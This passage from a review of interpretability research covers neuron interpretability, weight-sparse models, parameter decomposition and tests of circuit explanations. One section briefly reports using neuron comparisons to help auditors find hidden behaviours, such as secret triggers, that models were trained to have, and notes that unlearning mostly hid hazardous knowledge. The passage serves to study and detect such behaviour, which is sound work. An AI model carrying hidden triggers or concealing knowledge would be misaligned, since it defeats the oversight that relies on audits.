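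Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to mix unrelated things arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems and weak interpretability tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network had neurons that covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things to save space.

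Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts detecting things related to what it already detects. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

Other image models may be harder to interpret through their neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an older image classifier, and found that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

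Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a single neuron) have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In Bricken and colleagues' earlier one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

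*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

The team then traced what activates each neuron and which later components use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic.

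AI agents also experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways.

1. **Detection:** A model used the description to decide whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
2. **Simulation:** A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
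3. **Writing new text:** Guided by the description, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy because random text contains few near misses, so even a description as broad as Gao and colleagues' "stop" could pass. Simulation is more demanding but covers only strong activations. Writing new text shows that a description works beyond the examples it came from, but the description may still omit some of the neuron's other uses.

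### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Two November 2026 posts from Anthropic's Fellows programme focus on what neurons add to the residual stream. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used the Jacobian lens to translate neurons' output vectors into words. The lens, which comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), identifies concepts that a model is ready to express.

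One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" through its negative activations, both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on when the neuron is active does not mention the name.

A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This figure depends on whether the lens detects both concepts and on which concepts the researchers consider unrelated. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge spread over many neurons can still be readable.

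The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them and the concepts in their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

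Neurons require no labels or extra training, and they make it easy to compare a fine-tuned model with its original because each neuron has a counterpart in the other version. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them, such as responding to a secret trigger. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

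### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many of the strongest neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models, which have no mixture-of-experts layers.

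| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose, which leaves an investigator with more active neurons to explain on each token.

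These numbers are compatible with an agreement circuit of 100 neurons because the two studies ran different tests. Arora and colleagues left the other neurons at their average activations, which supplied whatever the test sentences had in common, and the circuit only had to favour one verb form over another. The scaling study set the other neurons to zero and measured how well the model predicted text in general.

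inneratom-ai also questions how sparse the mixture-of-experts model is. Tigges and colleagues left intact a "shared expert" that processes every token. Counting its neurons, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

The router can also make expert neurons look selective, because it sends each expert only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model from Goodfire's paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

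Even if a whole prediction needs many neurons, a small group might perform one recognisable part of the computation. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing the tasks in advance. For each of 10 million prompts, they found the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance and used a clustering algorithm to find groups.

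One group of six neurons, one in each of six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating the group changed the model's predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. The researchers then ablated all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping the six and four others that rank among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts of all kinds. This changed the predictions far less, with a median divergence of 0.053.

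The six neurons partly duplicate one another. With the rest of their layers removed, ablating any one of the six made almost no difference, although keeping only the strongest recovered most of the effect. A search that ablated neurons one at a time could have missed all six. Other groups depend more on individual neurons. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

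Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups, but these explained little of the model's behaviour. On new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution 10.3% of the time, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The share fell to 3.3% when a group had to account for the contributions of at least twelve layers. The method covers only the last token position and probably misses many groups, so the true share could be higher than 10.3%.

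### Disputes over thresholds and difficult cases

As Cammarata acknowledges, the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job depends on which activations count and how broadly one defines a job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata would count these weaker responses as offshoots of the main job, but a stricter judge could count them as separate jobs.

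Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the choice of activations also affects comparisons between neurons and learned features. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but they scored noticeably lower when it sampled the whole range. Weak activations may have little effect on predictions, as Tigges and colleagues' ablation suggests, but a description of a neuron that ignores them is incomplete.

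Heimersheim, co-author of the earlier guide to activation patching, welcomes the evidence that some apparently polysemantic neurons have a single meaning but doubts that studying neurons alone will be enough to understand language models. Models seem to perform more separate computations, including recalling facts, than they have neurons, which would prevent them from using a separate neuron for each one. Heimersheim also objects that many of Cammarata's experiments shrink a layer to as few as ten neurons. Superposition works well only with many dimensions, so its absence from such a small layer is weak evidence that large layers lack it too.

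In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two. On this view, models compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition in both places would cause too much interference. Neurons could then be interpretable even though the directions they read from and write to overlap.

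Another objection is that the tests use familiar text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that an early aim of the field was to anticipate unexpected and harmful behaviour, which good explanations of familiar text may not do. The post suggests testing neuron explanations on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, on gibberish, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether a researcher learns more about the model's behaviour from it than from reading the prompt.

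## Making the weights themselves sparse or separable

A circuit can be hard to interpret even when its individual neurons are easy to interpret. In a standard Transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream, so even a circuit of a thousand neurons can have 100,000 edges. Circuits of learned features are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because many unrelated pairs of features appear strongly connected. Anthropic researchers call such connections interference weights, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) explains why even a perfect dictionary of features would not remove them.

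Some researchers have therefore looked for sparsity in the weights instead of the activations. One approach is to train new models in which nearly every weight is zero. Another is to split an existing model's weights into simple components, only a few of which matter for any given input.

### Training with nearly all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small Transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

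A model with so few connections per neuron has little room to spread a concept over many neurons. Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights.

The team then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. Each node was a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one entry of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes, and each edge was a single non-zero weight. As in edge pruning, the team learned masks by gradient descent, but they masked nodes instead of edges. They replaced each removed node's activation with its average over the training text. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

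One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double marks. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the end of the string is constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's sign. A positive value promotes a double closing mark and a negative one promotes a single mark.

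This description covers every weight in the circuit. By comparison, each of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit contains nearly 200,000 weights, although that task is harder. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the preceding text, which suggested to the researchers that a long list would dilute the signal. The complete model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers found the error by studying the circuit and had not built it into the task. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections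 to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. They had also chosen the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity.

### The price in capability and compute

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

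If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant, which allows more possible positions for those weights. But the sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros reduce computing time very little.

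Gao and colleagues considered it unlikely that weight-sparse models would ever match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with 415.7 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. At most 90% of their weights are zero, so at least roughly 42 million are non-zero.

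Sparse models could still be useful if they helped explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewarded good predictions even when the computation started in one model and finished in the other. When the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results, which the team calls preliminary, show that the two models share some information, but not that they process it in the same way.

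### Small circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and also found smaller circuits than in a dense model, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. But the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model does not do. Drori used it to look for a circuit that would predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, in sentences where the right word was "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task.

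In another test, the prompts named two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those prompts, so they can't have been what the full model was using.

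Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. The experiments also set removed nodes to zero, rather than to averages as Gao and colleagues did, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights instead of task circuits. They deleted one MLP weight at a time, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to recognise such tokens. They then restored the weight only where the program applied. For example, if deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010 and this partial restoration reduces the rise to 0.002, the program accounts for 80% of the weight's effect.

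A program passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect while applying to no more than half of the text, and if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, about 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably, as did 10% in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description of when they matter, and such a description doesn't explain what a weight does.

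### Sparse factors for an existing model

Training from scratch may not be the only way to get sparse connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix $W$ of a trained model with the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few input dimensions and writes to a few output dimensions. The team fitted the factors to preserve the matrix's output on sample text, then ranked and ablated the units as if they were features.

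They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. After they trained the non-zero values further, the model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. About 68% of the weights were zero in both models, a much smaller share than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. When the team replaced one matrix at a time, the units gave smaller circuits than transcoder features did, but the evidence that people can understand the units is limited to a few examples.

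### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition leaves the original weights unchanged and writes them as a sum. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three conditions for the components:

- together they add up to the model's weights;
- as few as possible are necessary to reproduce the model's behaviour on any one input;
- each is as simple as possible.

These components are pieces of the layer itself, unlike a transcoder, which is a separate network that approximates the layer. In principle, a researcher could therefore edit a component and know exactly which weights would change. The method applies to attention matrices as well as MLPs.

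*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The researchers tested it on three toy models with known mechanisms: Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, a model that performed more computations than it had neurons, and a model that spread such computations over two layers. According to Apollo Research, where the work took place, the method largely recovered the right components, but it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together. It was also impractical for larger models, because each component was as large as the whole network.

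Stochastic parameter decomposition made the components much smaller. It splits each matrix into pieces that read one direction, $v_c$, and write another, $u_c$. A small extra network estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece at each token. The original model should then make the same predictions with the altered matrix

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

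for every permitted choice of the multipliers $m_c$. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay. A piece with an importance of 0 can be fully present, absent or anything in between. Training can't check every combination, so it samples them at random.

Testing many combinations matters because components can cancel out. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing just one shifts the logit by 3, but removing both has no effect, so if we only tested removing them together, we would conclude that both were unnecessary. In a reply to Drori's post, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition suggests that ordinary pruning exploits such cancellations by removing nodes in combinations where the resulting errors offset one another.

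### From toy models to a small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went further and searched for the combinations that do most damage. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), minimises

$$\beta_1 D_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c|^p + \beta_4 F + \beta_5 \Big\|W - \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}\Big\|^2$$

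The first term measures how far the predictions move from the original under the worst multipliers the search finds, and the second measures the same under random multipliers. The third penalises importance, averaged over tokens. $F$ adds a penalty for pieces that are often important, which discourages merging unrelated mechanisms. The last term keeps the sum of the pieces close to the real weights.

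They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, with an average of 205 active per token. The table shows how well different subsets of these pieces predicted text.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training compute for the original to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
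| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the pieces together describe the model well, but the few that the method marks as important for a token leave out a good deal. A search for harmful multipliers could still break the model. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, since even a correct decomposition might fail under an unrestricted search.

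VPD avoided feature splitting, an advantage over activation dictionaries. It requires unused pieces to be harmless whether they are on or off. If ten narrow pieces replaced one broad piece, with only one needed at a time, turning on the other nine would make the output too large. When the team increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas for transcoders it rose roughly in line with dictionary size.

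The pieces also revealed attention behaviour that is hard to see when looking at one head at a time. One pair, a query piece and a key piece, directs attention to recent tokens. It is strongest in a head that researchers would ordinarily label a previous-token head, but it also works through other heads in the same layer. Ablating the query piece reduced attention to recent tokens far more than ablating any other.

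VPD's advantage over transcoders in accuracy is less clear. It predicted text better for a given number of active units when each method used its usual training objective, but it had no consistent lead when both used the same objectives.

### Larger models and a return to activations

The May 2026 announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later results are less encouraging for VPD. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four passages that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

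| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder-style decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

A competing team ran this comparison, and better tuning might improve VPD's results. But Yan and colleagues also failed to make the original VPD as accurate as other methods when each replaced a single GPT-2 matrix.

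Cao and colleagues' alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition, learns residual stream features and pieces of the weights together. Each piece is active only when its matching feature is. Training compares the pieces' combined output with that of the original matrix, so it does not require backpropagating from the model's final predictions. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature had 6.7 times as large an effect on that feature, relative to other features, as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

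They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and found pieces that matched parts of Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. Removing one pair of pieces from an S-Inhibition Head greatly reduced the head's attention to the repeated name. Some pieces were too broad. For example, one covered any token after a name, but the circuit needs a signal specifically for the token after "John".

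Cao and colleagues gained scale by no longer requiring that the pieces add up to the original weights or that unused pieces be removable in any combination. These requirements had made parameter decomposition distinctive, but the group found that they gave mixed or worse results. The group notes that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so their method may share some of the weaknesses of activation dictionaries, including feature splitting, which VPD's stricter test was meant to prevent.

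The largest model that these studies decompose completely is GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, and Yan and colleagues decomposed one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. Decomposing a single matrix is enough to test whether the pieces are readable, but not to trace a circuit through the model.

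## How a circuit explanation is tested, and why several can pass

In a circuit explanation, a researcher claims that certain parts of a network produce a behaviour and that those parts carry out a particular algorithm. Faithfulness scores test the first claim. A circuit can score perfectly even if the researcher has misdescribed what its parts compute, so testing the second claim takes more specific experiments.

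### Causal scrubbing

Suppose a network adds three one-digit numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher thinks that one part, U, computes *a* + *b* and a later part adds *c*.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests such a hypothesis by making every replacement of activations that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. If U holds only *a* + *b*, its activations on (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) should be interchangeable, because *a* + *b* is 3 in both. The experimenter swaps the second activation into the first run and checks that the answer is still 6. The experimenter also replaces any activation that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with one from a random input. If performance drops, the hypothesis is missing something.

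Passing is less informative when the hypothesis is vague. If the hypothesis is only that U depends on all three numbers, it rules out no information that U might carry, so the test permits no swaps and the hypothesis passes automatically.

Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites this work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. It also cites a finding that Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. Averaging over many sentences can hide such failures.

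### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing tests whether the model's answer stays the same when the supposed variable is kept fixed. An interchange intervention uses activation patching to change the variable, then compares the model's answer with the one the algorithm would give under the same change.

Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 7) as the source. In the algorithm, *a* + *b* is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Putting the 9 into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then copies U's activation from the source run into the base run. The network's answer depends on what U really holds:

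| What U holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| *a* only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final total | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

One swap is not enough. If the source were (4, 5, 6), the first two rows would both give 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. For a set of inputs $X$, an algorithm $A$ with a variable $V$, and a network $N$ with a matching location $H$,

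$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here $V \leftarrow V(s)$ means setting the variable to its value on the source input $s$ while running the base input $b$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match. With one-digit numbers there are 1,000 inputs and a million base-source pairs. A location that the network ignores would still score 6.7%, because *a* + *b* is the same for both inputs in 6.7% of pairs.

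If the network and the algorithm agree under every intervention of this kind, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as translating first and making the matching change in the algorithm.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, learns an invertible "alignment map" $\phi$, normally a rotation of the activation space. The experimenter applies $\phi$ to both activations, swaps a chosen few of the resulting coordinates, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the original space. Gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. Learning $\phi$ makes the method more flexible, but because $\phi$ is trained to produce agreement, a high score is less surprising than it would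 be for a location chosen in advance.

### Scores that depend on the experimenter's choices

A faithfulness score depends on how the experimenter disables everything outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a task that involves copying from a sequence of random words. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, replacing the values of removed edges with those from corrupted prompts. When tested with the same kind of replacement, circuits in all but the smallest model kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. When the researchers set the removed activations to zero instead, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models. Replacing the activations with their average values gave accuracies between 14% and 68%.

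On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the circuits kept about 90–94% of the models' accuracy when activations outside the circuit were replaced with values from corrupted prompts. When they were replaced with zeros, the circuits were right 33–51% of the time, no better than guessing. Some of this difference is expected because the search had optimised the circuits for corrupted-prompt values. Still, a circuit's score is hard to interpret unless the ablation method is reported with it.

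Test results also depend on whether the test keeps individual edges or whole components. Many studies keep a selected component's entire output, even when the search selected only some of its outgoing edges. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a set of edges shared by the circuits from all input conditions answered 12% of the copying questions correctly on its own. Keeping every outgoing edge from the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, so most of the accuracy in this looser test depended on edges outside the circuit.

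### Self-repair and duplicate pathways

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that an experimenter has removed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023. Some duplication is present even when nothing has been removed. When Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer into the residual stream at once, each drawing on a different part of the text.

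*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of why this causes trouble. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. There are three circuits that reproduce the output when everything outside them is set to zero:

| Circuit | Reproduces the output | Correct when A is forced to 1 | Correct when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
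| A alone | yes | yes | no |
| B alone | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

Faithfulness does not distinguish between the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both. Preferring smaller circuits would rule out the one with both, which is the only complete description. The circuits can be told apart by forcing each node to 1 in turn when $X$ is 0. With A forced to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0 because it does not include A. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. These are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value each node takes when $X$ is 1.

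The example is easy because its designers knew where the duplicate pathways were. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

Researchers also can't check every candidate circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, even without counting edges or neurons. Adolfi and colleagues (2025) showed that finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable in general, so no efficient method can be expected to solve every case. Search methods may still work well on trained networks, but they can't guarantee that a smaller or different circuit doesn't exist.

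### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Very small networks allow an exhaustive search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then used both of the usual methods for finding an explanation.

One study started from circuits, running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then listed every way of labelling each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit and 45,543 in total. The study also started from algorithms, testing two candidate formulas for XOR. Between them, the two formulas could be placed in the network in 159 ways with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and each formula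 had at least one such placement.

A second network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 labellings. Four of the 56 formulas for XOR aligned perfectly, in 12 placements.

One circuit in this second network shows where some of the labellings come from. The activation of a neuron in its first layer is high when both inputs are 0, intermediate when only one is 1, and low when both are 1. The neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off is set at −0.003 and "neither" if it is set at 0.321. Both labels are consistent with the data, but they lead to different explanations of the next layer.

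These counts overstate the number of truly different explanations. The neuron just described could simply be counting the 1s, and it has two labels partly because the method allowed only two values per neuron. The four aligned formulas also form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ mainly in whether a step computes a statement or its negation. But even after settling on the simplest formula, its location in the network was ambiguous, because two neurons in the first layer could play the same role in it.

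As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have to do far more than these toy networks, so the counts may not carry over to them.

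Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone.

### Matching almost any algorithm to any network

In the XOR network, only four of the 56 formulas aligned, so the interchange test did exclude most candidates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it would exclude almost nothing if the alignment map could be any invertible function. Their theorem has five conditions:

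- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer discards information, so different inputs always produce different activations;
- from every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

Suppose someone wants to show that the adding network computes *a* + *b*, when it does something else. Its activation on (1, 2, 3) identifies the input because no information has been lost. A flexible enough map can recover the input from that activation, compute 1 + 2 itself, and put the result, 3, in one coordinate and a record of the whole input in the others.

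The experimenter replaces the 3 with the source's 9. The inverse map must then turn the 9 and the recorded (1, 2, 3) into an activation for which the network outputs 12. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists, so a lookup table can supply it. The explanation passes the test perfectly, and the same method would work for *b* + *c*. The map carries out the algorithm, so the network only has to provide distinguishable activations and a way to produce each answer.

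The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on Pythia models performing the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names were repeated in the same order or in reverse. The maps reached near-perfect IIA on models with random weights, which cannot do the task and so fall outside the theorem. For the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers worked at every stage of training, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

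Training did not always find a map that worked. On a simpler network, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% IIA even with a non-linear map, probably because the map was too small. More importantly, maps trained on the indirect-object task failed on sentences with names absent from training. A map that has memorised what to do for particular names is not a good explanation, and testing it on new names reveals the memorisation.

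Restricting the map to rotations rules out the trick, but it also assumes the network stores its variables linearly. Allowing non-linear maps avoids that assumption but leaves no principled limit on how much of the computation the map may perform. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They suggest choosing the kind of map case by case and paying more attention to whether maps generalise. Linear maps tracked the model's real progress, which may favour linear storage here, but they say they cannot justify that intuition formally.

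### Different circuits with the same function

Different circuits for one behaviour can implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026, kept the copying task fixed and varied only word frequency. It ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits for rare words were larger in every model but the smallest, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, so the circuits looked specialised. But circuits from the same band still differed a great deal. In the largest model, only 21–27% of a band's edges appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits from those runs performed about equally well on one another's test data.

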